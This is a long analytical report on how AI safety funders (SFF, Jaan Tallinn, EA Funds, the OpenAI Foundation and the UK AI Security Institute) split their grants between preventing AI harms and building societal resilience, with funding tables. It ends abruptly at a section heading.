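SFF recommended $34.33 million in the round, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected. One analyst assigned each of the 89 recipients one or two causes, based on their websites and their work over the previous two years. The minimum estimate for a cause counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly or solely on it. The maximum adds the full grant of every organisation that does some work on it, and the best guess is the average of the two.

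| Cause | Minimum ($m) | Best guess ($m) | Maximum ($m) | Share of best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.17 | 29.40 | 30.62 | 86% |
| Biosecurity | 2.25 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.5% |
| Various | 1.32 | 2.11 | 2.89 | 6% |

The method suits a list like SFF's, where nearly every grant is for "general support", so the stated purpose gives little information. Its weakness is that the midpoint in effect assigns half of a shared organisation's grant to each cause, however the organisation spends the money. The analyst expected corrections to move no category by more than a few percent. A change of a few percentage points would make little difference to the AI figure, but it could nearly double the biosecurity figure or cut it in half.

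Two grants on SFF's list make up the whole $2.25 million minimum for biosecurity. SecureDNA, which provides DNA synthesis screening, was due to receive $1.5 million, and SecureBio $754,000. SecureDNA's grant was one of the four largest in the round, so SFF's evaluators placed some value on resilience. But the total depends on very few decisions. Three panels reviewed applications, and nearly all of SecureDNA's money and all of SecureBio's came from one of them, the Main Track Recommenders. The panel for projects on fairness recommended nothing for either.

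SFF also created an artificial Recommender by averaging everyone's estimates, and it too gave the two groups nothing. This could mean that most evaluators cared little about biosecurity or thought the Main Track had already given the groups enough.

A grant's cause doesn't settle whether it pays for prevention or resilience. SecureBio, for example, also tests AI systems, and has received money from the industry-backed AI Safety Fund to evaluate AI agents that could carry out harmful tasks. A general grant to SecureBio could pay for prevention or resilience, so it is unassigned under the rule. Counting only SecureDNA as resilience gives a share of about 4%. Adding the analyst's best guesses for biosecurity and other catastrophic risks raises it to 8%.

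The largest recommendation in the AI category, $2.04 million, was for the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario. The round also supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000) and the training programme MATS ($289,000). None of these general-support grants acts directly on a model or protects anything from one, so it would be wrong to count the full 86% as prevention.

SFF may not have paid out all of this money, because it offered $9.7 million of the total as matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. The last matching deadline was 30 September 2026. The published list of new pledges adds up to $8.83 million and includes none for SecureDNA or SecureBio. If the organisations on that list had raised nothing from other donors, biosecurity's share would have risen from 7% to about 10%, because the total would have shrunk while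 the biosecurity grants stayed nearly the same.

### Food after a catastrophe

The same analyst had the impression that SFF used to support a wider range of causes, including resilience to all kinds of global catastrophe, and that AI had since crowded them out, but hadn't examined earlier rounds in the same depth. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to keep people fed if a catastrophe wrecks normal agriculture or trade, provides a rough test of this.

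By June 2022, ALLFED had received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds worth about $27 million up to the end of 2021 and another $8 million in the first half of 2022, so ALLFED had received around 4% or 5% of everything the fund had distributed. In 2025, the recommended grant was $30,000, but ALLFED had already been awarded a $40,000 advance, which replaced it. The advance was about 0.1% of the round.

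Denkenberger, ALLFED's co-founder, wrote that SFF had provided most of ALLFED's funding for years. He said ALLFED learned at the end of 2024 that it would get far less because SFF's priorities had moved towards AI safety. He was appealing for donations at the time, so he had a reason to stress the loss, but SFF's figures fit his account. SFF expected to distribute $34.9 million in 2025, up from $19.9 million in its main round the year before, so a shrinking budget can't explain the cut.

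Another possible cause is that SFF changed its procedure in 2024, adding separate panels for projects on freedom and fairness. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) acknowledges that changes to the process affected where funding went. But the new panels didn't simply displace ALLFED, since the freedom panel was the only one to recommend anything for it in 2025.

The impression is right about ALLFED, but one organisation can't establish a trend for a whole field. The cut also doesn't show that SFF had come to prefer prevention to resilience as a response to AI. ALLFED prepares for nuclear winters and volcanic eruptions as well as anything AI might cause, and its grants were never clearly labelled as AI funding. SFF moved money from general catastrophes to AI, and most of the organisations it chose to fund in that area happened to work on AI itself.

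The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to broaden its giving again in 2026. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) sets aside $14 million to $28 million for the main round, and $6 million to $12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. None of the separate rounds is for disaster preparedness, though food projects might qualify for the climate round, which includes agricultural innovation.

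Under the sorting rule, the self-enhancement round counts as resilience because the research would change people rather than AI systems. This oddly puts it in the same category as a hospital's backup generator. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) presents enhancement, especially of intelligence, as a way for people to keep pace with AI that might otherwise replace them. The round is only $2 million to $4 million, but that is more than the 2025 round gave to SecureDNA.

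### Jaan Tallinn and limits on AI

Tallinn is interested in both halves of prevention: alignment, which dominates descriptions of AI safety funding, and capability control. In 2023 he told Semafor (*Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*) that the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power developers may use to train a model. A cap would limit what developers can build even if no one has worked out how to align it. He had invested in Anthropic, which he considered more careful than its rivals, but still thought its new models too risky.

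Tallinn's published funding priorities have followed the same approach, and have included legal liability, labelling requirements, certification of data centres, speed limits and a global off-switch for AI. All act on AI systems, their developers or the computers they use, and none would help a society cope with an AI system that got past the limits. Critics have objected that the proposals are complicated to enforce and put little pressure on AI companies, and Tallinn has acknowledged that the list needed updating.

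According to a copy of SFF's home page held by Longterm Wiki, the donors' priorities guide the evaluators, but the evaluators are free to support other work and sometimes do. The large SecureDNA grant is one example.

In one case, the funding closely matches the priorities. In 2024 SFF held a separate round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI chips that let others check or restrict how the chips are used. It recommended $4.1 million, about a sixth of the $24 million in that year's two rounds. The mechanisms could support a compute cap by showing whether a data centre was complying. This one method of capability control attracted more SFF money in 2024 than biosecurity did in the whole 2025 round.

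SFF also accounts for only part of Tallinn's giving. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants to final recipients in 2024. Even if he had paid for both of that year's SFF rounds in full, they would have made up less than half of that total. SFF's percentages therefore apply to his giving as a whole only if the rest is divided the same way.

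### Smaller funders

EA Funds, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a narrower Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million to start. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000 and totaling just under $35 million. The new fund will concentrate on technical safety, governance, field-building and forecasting. It will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI.

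That restriction will probably push the fund towards prevention. EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has little expertise in them. Some resilience work would still qualify, such as a project to catch orders of AI-designed DNA. Most grants will be under $150,000, and the fund aims to help people start organisations that larger funders can later support.

The AI Safety Fund, whose second group of grants went mostly to prevention, has just over $10 million in total. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the money comes from the Forum's four founding companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The fund's stated purpose is to make frontier models safer and to support independent, standardised evaluations, so it has favoured prevention from the start. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, which had run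 it, announced its own closure in June 2025. The remaining money will go to narrow research projects on urgent problems in AI safety and security.

The totals above exclude grants from Longview Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic Ventures, which also fund AI safety. They also exclude Humanity AI, a coalition of large US foundations that are not specialist AI safety donors. Humanity AI is at the edge of the field, but it matters to the split because any money its members spend on protecting jobs, schools or elections from the effects of AI would count as resilience, and specialist donors give little AI-labelled money to this kind of resilience. An extra $30 million a year would be small compared with Coefficient Giving's AI commitments, but it would at least match Coefficient Giving's entire funding call on global health and wellbeing.

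## What the OpenAI Foundation counts as AI resilience

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that makes ChatGPT, has pledged $25 billion for AI resilience and medical research. This is by far the largest pledge to anything called AI resilience. But the foundation uses the term so broadly that it includes research on making AI models safe, which is prevention under the sorting rule.

### From $7.6 million to a $25 billion pledge

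Until recently the foundation was a small donor. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists $7,610,333 in grants. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that these grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, presumably the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. Another $950,000 went to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on superalignment, which means aligning AI systems that are more capable than people. The two grants made up about a quarter of that year's giving, and both paid mostly or entirely for prevention.

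In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave the foundation 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. That month the foundation pledged $25 billion. The pledge had no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At $1 billion a year, the full amount would take 25 years to pay out.

The pledge also did not specify how much would go to each cause. The OpenAI Foundation's home page gives a single figure for an "initial" commitment across both programmes. There is no more reason to assume that AI resilience will get a tenth of the money than half, but even a tenth would be $2.5 billion, well above the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

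The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Community organisations received $40.5 million of that in December, so hardly any can have gone to AI safety.

In March 2026, board chair Bret Taylor announced larger plans in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. He said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Some of this money counts towards the $25 billion.

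The first figure for AI resilience alone came in June, when Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That is 17 times everything the foundation gave in 2024, although the 2024 figure covers only grants already made. Zaremba said the foundation would share details soon.

### The four areas of the programme

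In March the programme had three areas: biosecurity, model safety, and children and young people. By June the foundation had added cyber defence. Zaremba's essay explains what each is meant to fund:

- Bio-resilience is for defences that work against any pathogen. It covers keeping dangerous expertise, equipment and materials away from attackers, spotting outbreaks early, and developing protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures.
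- Cyber-resilience is mainly for important organisations that can't afford to adopt AI-based defences as fast as large companies can. It also covers preparation for new security problems that more advanced AI may bring.
- AI model safety is for independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely, and alignment science.
- The young people area starts with independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships.

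AI model safety is prevention, because all of this work studies or acts on AI systems. Taylor's description in March also included stronger industry standards, a mild form of capability control. Evaluation is the least certain fit because it is hard to classify anywhere, but the foundation groups it with alignment and wants it to make models safer.

Nearly all of the Foundation's bio-resilience work is resilience rather than prevention. The possible exception is keeping expertise away from attackers, which could include stopping a chatbot from sharing it. The area is broader than Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity projects, whose core priorities did not include detection or medical countermeasures. Taylor said the biosecurity work would also prepare for natural outbreaks, so some of it may be general health security labeled as AI resilience.

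Cyber-resilience is the simplest to classify, since helping organisations defend themselves is resilience even when the tools are AI models. Zaremba wants the findings of research on young people to guide both the design of AI products and the decisions of schools and families, so the money for it is assigned to neither prevention nor resilience until there are details of individual projects, like OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers.

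Zaremba defines AI resilience as the whole "ecosystem approach" needed to reduce AI's risks, and AJC (2025) similarly explained the term as ways to minimise them. That definition includes alignment, so the foundation isn't being misleading when it counts prevention as resilience.

### How much of the $130 million is resilience

Zaremba's essay gives no amounts for the four areas, so the divisions in the table are invented. They show what would happen if model safety took a tenth, a quarter or a half of the $130 million. The last column assumes that the other three areas receive equal amounts and treats research on young people as unassigned.

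| Model safety's share | Model safety ($m) | Other three areas ($m) | Biological and cyber defence only ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 13 | 117 (90%) | 78 (60%) |
| A quarter | 32.5 | 97.5 (75%) | 65 (50%) |
| A half | 65 | 65 (50%) | 43 (33%) |

So resilience could plausibly be anything from a third to nine-tenths of the money, while an analyst who relied on the programme's name would record 100%. Model safety is one of the programme's four areas, but grants vary too much in size to assume it gets a quarter of the money. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for the alignment organisation Resolution, for example, was larger than this whole group of grants.

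Even the lowest figure would make the foundation a substantial funder of AI-labelled resilience. That figure would be two-thirds of the $65 million that Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025, and not all of the $65 million was for resilience to AI. The highest figure for model safety would be well under half of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety research in the same year. If these grants are typical, the foundation will change total funding for resilience more than total funding for prevention.

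### The jobs programme

The foundation's $250 million programme on jobs and economic futures is separate from the $130 million. In a footnote, Zaremba calls the economic effects of AI "part of the broader AI resilience agenda" and says the foundation is developing this work separately because of its scale.

The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, a Russian-language summary of a Reuters report, lists three uses for the $250 million: studying how AI affects the labour market, helping people and communities that are already losing jobs, and finding fairer ways to share the economic gains. Like help for people who have lost jobs, labour-market research is resilience if its purpose is to reduce the harm, because it studies workers and employers rather than AI systems. Sharing the gains is harder to classify, because paying everyone part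 of the profits from AI might be a good idea even if nobody lost a job.

The programme belongs in the count, but on the separate line for help for workers, because counting it as resilience would hide most of the uncertainty about model safety's share. If all $250 million counted as resilience, resilience would make up 83% to 97% of the combined $380 million, depending on whether model safety took half or a tenth of the other $130 million. The foundation would then look overwhelmingly committed to resilience, mainly because of money for workers. Without that money, resilience would make up 50% to 90% of the remaining $130 million under the same assumptions.

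According to The Insider, the foundation planned to announce the first specific initiatives for the $250 million later in 2026 and to run some programmes itself. A count of grants might not include money the foundation spends on its own programmes.

### The People-First AI Fund

The People-First AI Fund is easier to leave out of the count. Its first $50 million was the $40.5 million for 208 community groups in December 2025 plus $9.5 million in 2026. The second $50 million is for organisations in 35 US states and Washington, D.C. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities for this round are community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism.

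The fund mostly helps non-profits explore uses of AI, such as helping people obtain housing or disability benefits. One argument for counting it as resilience is Taylor's statement that community programmes should help people adapt to the changes AI brings. A local newspaper might teach readers to recognise faked videos, for example. But the fund's grants are unrestricted, and recipients don't have to use AI at all. If the fund counted as AI safety spending, all $100 million would be unassigned.

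The same goes for the foundation's $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. Better services may well make a city more resilient in the everyday sense, but the partnership's stated aim is to use AI, not to limit its harms.

### What the foundation has funded since June

The foundation has published much more detail about its health grants than Zaremba gave about resilience. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named several of the projects. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* gives sums for some of them, down to $500,000 for a plan to collect the records of bankrupt biotechnology companies. The article also reports that the foundation's largest grant by then was $100 million in August for the Common Health Coalition,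 which helps people get treatment for hepatitis C. In April, the foundation announced another $100 million in life sciences funding for work on Alzheimer's disease.

| Programme | Announced in 2026 ($m) | Treatment in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | 325 | Left out |
| Jobs and economic futures | 250 | Resilience, on its own line |
| AI resilience | 130 | Prevention, resilience and unassigned |
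| People-First AI Fund | 59.5 | Left out |
| Total | 764.5 | |

The table leaves out the $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation because the OpenAI Foundation may not be providing all the money. It also combines money at different stages, since the health figure is for grants and the jobs figure is an initial commitment. Health has received two and a half times as much as AI resilience. If the $25 billion were divided in the same proportion, resilience would get about $7 billion, but a few months of grants are weak evidence of how the Foundation will divide a pledge that could take decades to fulfil.

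The foundation may have approved more than these announcements suggest. On 4 December 2026, the Chinese business site TMTPost reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. If the report is right, the foundation approved as much in eight months as it had planned to invest in a year.

The $1 billion figure needs confirmation. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a short item credited to another Chinese outlet, Jiemian, attributes it to the foundation's latest tax filing. That filing describes the foundation's finances at the end of 2025, so it would not normally include grants approved in 2026. The figure may have come from a spokesperson. EconoTimes covered the foundation's finances on the same day and gave the total for 2025, but not the $1 billion.

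If the $1 billion is correct and includes everything in the table, about $235 million is unaccounted for. The AI resilience programme's share of the $1 billion would be 13% if it received none of that money and about 37% if it received all of it, so most of the $1 billion would be for something else in either case.

In August, Teraz.sk's *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) reported that OpenAI would support research against the use of AI to make biological weapons. The Slovak news site tagged the story "NTI", probably the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity. This may be a resilience grant, but the headline names OpenAI, which could mean the company or the foundation, and the research could concern either models or defences outside them.

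OpenAI the company also spends money on both prevention and resilience, and its announcements are easily confused with the foundation's. The largest example is its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that in September 2026 the company committed $1 billion to the programme as subsidised access, training and technical help. This is resilience spending, but it is separate from the foundation's plan to invest $1 billion. Its value also depends on how OpenAI prices its products. A utility that gets a $100,000 subscription for $20,000 has received $80,000 of support on paper, but that support may cost OpenAI much less to provide.

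One of the company's smaller grants is $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, which Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported in February. The company also uses the word "resilience" loosely. The Korea Times reports that it is giving $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, to 14 projects on economic opportunity and social resilience. One of them, at Yonsei University in Seoul, will use AI to analyse how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. This work could strengthen democracy, but it isn't obviously a defence against AI.

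### Whether the foundation has a conflict of interest

The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, and OpenAI's products create some of the risks the foundation wants to reduce. According to EconoTimes, the foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. A 1% rise in their value would add $1.67 billion, nearly 13 times the AI resilience grants that Zaremba announced. The foundation therefore gains if the public sees AI's advance as something to prepare for rather than slow down.

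In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, Heath (2026) interprets the word "resilience" as a sign that Zaremba and OpenAI are comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and "something to be withstood". Zaremba had told him, "There is no way to align fire."

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some leaders of other charities question the foundation's governance and independence. One of them, Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation, called its first community grants "embarrassingly small" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources. The Chronicle also notes that much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. Even public-spirited grantmakers there therefore have a reason to want a high share price, since they would have more money to give away. Inside Philanthropy reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, with the foundation still in control of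 the company.

Zaremba says alignment remains critical and "central to our work", but is not enough. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, whereas the foundation now sees alignment as only one part of what society needs. He told Heath that even the safest models from OpenAI would not solve the problem of lost jobs or stop criminals from using another company's model. These are good reasons to fund resilience, whatever the foundation's financial interests.

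His comparison with fire is less convincing, because his own programme funds alignment research, which nobody would do for something that couldn't be aligned. Electricity, his essay's other main comparison, fits the programme better. Insulated wires and circuit breakers made the electrical system itself safer, as alignment is supposed to do for AI, and independent laboratories tested electrical products. By the sorting rule's logic, these measures are closer to prevention than to resilience. His history therefore supports working on the technology as well as preparing for its effects.

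The breakdown of the $130 million would be a fair test of his claim that alignment is central. The claim would be hard to defend if model safety as a whole received $13 million, and much easier if it received $65 million.

However, more money for model safety would not remove the conflict of interest. None of the four areas Zaremba describes would restrict which systems developers may build. Independent evaluations and industry standards might persuade a company to delay a release, but they would not force it to. Jaan Tallinn supports a cap on computing power even though it could reduce the value of his investment in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation may simply think such limits are a matter for governments. But alignment research can make OpenAI's products more reliable and easier to sell, while a cap could cost the foundation billions, so its critics would expect it to leave out capability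 limits.

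## Britain's grants for alignment and for societal resilience

The UK AI Security Institute has run separate grant programmes for societal resilience (the Systemic AI Safety Grants) and alignment (the Alignment Project), so its spending is easier to compare than the OpenAI Foundation's. The Alignment Project is now much larger, partly because companies and foundations have added money to it. However, in October 2026 the British government promised far more for resilience outside both programmes than the institute has ever given in grants.

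### What the systemic grants pay for

The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the £8.5 million at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) described a plan to award about 20 exploratory grants first and then invite more substantial proposals. When applications opened that October, the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million, which left £4.5 million for later phases.

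According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a list of answers for applicants, researchers could study how AI might expose weaknesses in the economy, critical infrastructure, schools, the media, the law or health care. They could also gather missing data, or propose and test ways to make these systems more resilient. The AI Security Institute used the example of a cyberattack to distinguish this research from its other work. A capability evaluation measures how much a model could help the attacker, while systemic research examines how vulnerable the infrastructure is and how to make it less so.

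More than 300 teams applied. External reviewers shortlisted 82 of them, an expert panel assessed those, and the UK AI Security Institute chose 20. Four of the winners show what resilience research can involve:

- The Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-generated disinformation could turn a security incident into public disorder, and how to reduce that risk.
- Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them, rather as accident investigators do after a plane crash.
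- Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London is studying what workplaces need in order to counter systemic risks from AI. The institute's summary of the programme mentions AI risk training for union workers, which is probably part of this project.
- King's College London and two robotics and maritime firms are working on the skills of people who operate AI-controlled machinery. An operator who rarely takes manual control may not be ready to do so when the system fails.

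Unlike this work, some of the other projects might change an AI model. One Oxford team is working on decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which is alignment research. Another Oxford team is developing tests and certification for AI agents that operate computers. Projects in Edinburgh and London study how AI agents compete and cooperate. All four count as prevention under the sorting rule.

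The institute has a good reason to include research on groups of agents. Thousands of trading agents reacting to one another could crash a market even if each did what its owner wanted. That would be a failure of the financial system more than of any one model. But the researchers are still studying AI systems, and a likely remedy is to change how the agents behave.

Judging by their titles and the institute's brief descriptions, seven of the 20 projects are for resilience, four are for prevention, and nine could be for either. One of the nine, PRIV-LOC, aims to stop AI from working out where someone took a photograph. The researchers might do this by changing the model, which would be prevention, or by altering photographs before people post them, which would be resilience. If every project received the same amount, £1.4 million of the £4 million would be for resilience, £0.8 million for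 prevention, and £1.8 million for projects that could be either.

The institute expected the projects to produce findings within 12 months, but it does not appear to have published results for the programme as a whole. Individual teams may have published papers. These were seed grants of at most £200,000, so even successful projects might have produced little more than a prototype or a better account of the problem.

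### The second phase and the Challenge Fund

There is no public evidence that the second phase ever opened. In mid-2025 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed the systemic programme as closed, with its 20 projects under way, and did not mention another phase. The first phase was largely preparation for the second. One of its main criteria for success was to identify promising directions for larger grants, which is of little use if no larger grants follow.

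The missing £4.5 million may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which the institute opened on 5 March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the fund's size as £5 million, close to the missing amount, and the fund also covers societal resilience. But no public document links the two sums, and a department that wanted a more flexible fund could have used other money.

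The Challenge Fund pays for both prevention and resilience. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards against misuse, control of misaligned models, alignment, and societal resilience. The first three are prevention. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the £5 million fund could support 25 to 100 projects. In July 2025, a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government website for public contracts, gave the same range, which suggests that the fund was still taking applications. Without a list of awards and their amounts, none of the £5 million can be assigned to either prevention or resilience. An equal division between the four areas would give resilience £1.25 million.

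### The Alignment Project

The institute announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the institute named the first 60 grants. The average grant is therefore about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a systemic grant. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

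The project funds research on control and alignment, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. Both are prevention, so the project is much easier to classify than the systemic grants.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes LawZero's work and two other projects, including one by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce capable models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution. The team will test it on larger models and examine whether developers could use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

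The other project applies economics to AI. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues work on mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives affect people's behaviour. They want to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and how much safety or capability is lost as a result. They will also study "memory design", or deciding what an AI system remembers. Employers have no such power over their workers' memories, so this may offer a new way of controlling AI. The project is also meant to help design institutions around deployed AI systems. This work is closer to prevention than to resilience, because the aim is to govern how the AI behaves.

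A second round of alignment grants was due to open in summer 2026. The project's website later described a similar programme that year as unlikely, although the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The institute has therefore missed its timetable for alignment as well as for systemic grants, though only after awarding far more money for alignment. So the lack of a second systemic phase isn't enough to show that it lost interest in resilience.

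### Government money and partners' money

The £27 million includes private money. OpenAI's $7.5 million, which the institute counts as £5.6 million, makes up 21% of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that the institute added in February 2026. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funders joined at the same time, but the British institute has not said how much each gave.

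The original £15 million also came from a coalition, which included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI safety institute and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The British government's share must therefore be less than the £21.4 million left after subtracting OpenAI's money, and could be well under £15 million.

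The partners also have some control over what they fund, so the Alignment Project is in some ways several budgets with a common application process. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and those outside government may set their own grant terms. Recipients can get computing credits as well as cash, so the £27 million, like OpenAI's Daybreak commitment, may overstate what the support costs its providers.

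### Why the systemic share is either 24% or 13%

On announced totals, the systemic grants make up £8.5 million of the two programmes' combined £35.5 million, or 24%. If only the first systemic phase is counted, they make up £4 million of £31 million, or 13%. The government promised the other £4.5 million for later phases, but the institute does not seem to have awarded it.

The 13% is the better measure of what researchers have received. The Alignment Project's website describes the £27 million as money awarded in its first round, so the 24% compares money promised for resilience with money awarded for alignment. Of the money promised when the two programmes launched, 36% was for resilience. Since then the Alignment Project has grown by 80%, while the systemic programme has awarded less than half of what the government promised.

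Whether to include partners' money matters about as much. The table shows the systemic share under several assumptions. The last row uses an invented figure for the government's contribution.

| Alignment money counted | Systemic share, with £8.5m promised | Systemic share, with £4m first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fund (£27m) | 24% | 13% |
| Without OpenAI's money (£21.4m) | 28% | 16% |
| Total at launch (£15m) | 36% | 21% |
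| Invented government share (£7.5m) | 53% | 35% |

If the government provided only £7.5 million of the alignment money, it split its own funding promises almost evenly between the two programmes. No outside funder appears to have added money to the systemic grants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have a commercial interest in alignment research but less to gain from a study of public disorder. The 13% therefore partly reflects what AI companies wanted to pay for.

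Adding the Challenge Fund widens the range. With the £4 million first phase and the whole Alignment Project, resilience would get 11% of the three programmes' combined money if none of the Challenge Fund went to it, and 25% if all of it did. If the fund were split equally between its four areas, the share would be 15%. These figures treat all 20 systemic projects as resilience. Counting only the seven clear cases, and nothing from the Challenge Fund, would reduce the share to about 4%.

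The systemic programme funded 20 of more than 300 applications (just under 7%) and the Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 (just over 7%), so a shortage of applicants doesn't explain the gap. The systemic programme also had stricter eligibility rules. A UK organisation had to lead each project and could pass no more than 30% of the grant to partners abroad, while the Alignment Project accepted researchers from anywhere.

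The systemic programme made a quarter of the 80 grants but awarded only 13% of the money because its grants were much smaller. The institute deliberately kept them small to explore a new field before making larger grants. Alignment was more established, and its researchers may have been more ready to use £1 million. A second systemic phase would have shown more clearly how much the institute was willing to spend on resilience.

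### The institute's own budget

Grants are a small part of what the institute does. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that runs it, gives the institute's budget as £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The department describes the £240 million for those four later years as enough to maintain current operations. The whole first phase of systemic grants equals 6% of the 2025/26 budget. The department doesn't say how much of the institute's budget goes to grants.

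Much of the rest presumably pays for the institute's own researchers, who include more than 100 technical staff and work mostly on AI models. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. In the first four, researchers mainly test what models can do and whether their safeguards hold. Other teams study how to evaluate models, bring out their full capabilities or improve their safeguards. Nearly all of this is prevention under the sorting rule.

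These teams do some resilience work. For example, the cyber team planned to study which organisations are most vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks and how to give defenders an advantage. The criminal misuse team planned to share its findings to help police decide where to put their resources. Both teams also advise developers on making models refuse harmful requests, so even a published budget for each team would not fully separate prevention from resilience.

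The institute does have a Societal Resilience Team, which the research agenda describes as a new activity for 2025. The team monitors how people and organisations use AI, and assesses the risks for the government. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* explains its four priorities:

- Critical overreliance is a danger if the people running energy grids or supply chains depend on AI for important decisions and it fails.
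- Emotional dependence can develop when people, especially the young, use chatbots as companions.
- Fraud and crime may increase as AI makes scams more convincing and easier to run at scale.
- Financial instability could result from AI agents reacting to one another's trades.

To study these risks, the team plans to find out where people use AI without approval, which groups are most vulnerable, and how harm to individuals could grow into a wider crisis. It then tests possible technical and legal remedies. Most of this work is resilience, although research on emotional dependence could also lead a developer to redesign a chatbot. The team also funds outside research on its priorities through the Challenge Fund.

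The UK AI Security Institute has not published the team's budget. Even at 5% of £60 million, or £3 million a year, the team would spend more than the whole first phase of systemic grants within a year and a half. The institute may therefore have moved its resilience work in-house instead of reducing it. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience and testing of models and their safeguards.

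### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* explains that the new name reflects the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a focus on larger-scale risks, including cybersecurity, and on strengthening resilience against them.

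The institute continued its work on resilience after the change. It had invited applications for the systemic grants under its old name and announced the winners under the new one. Less than three weeks after the change, it opened the Challenge Fund with societal resilience as a priority, and in the same year it made the subject one of its six research areas. Emotional dependence on chatbots was also a priority, which suggests that the institute's concerns extended beyond national security.

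The balance may still have moved towards prevention. UKAuthority reported a growing emphasis on technical solutions, including better safeguards, alignment and control, and the £15 million Alignment Project followed that summer. But the institute had worked mainly on models from the start. It acknowledged this in its first guidance on systemic grants, in May 2024, and presented the programme as a way to widen its work. The new name could have encouraged the later spending on alignment, but so could the interest of outside funders or the rapid improvement of AI models.

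### Resilience in the October 2026 Budget

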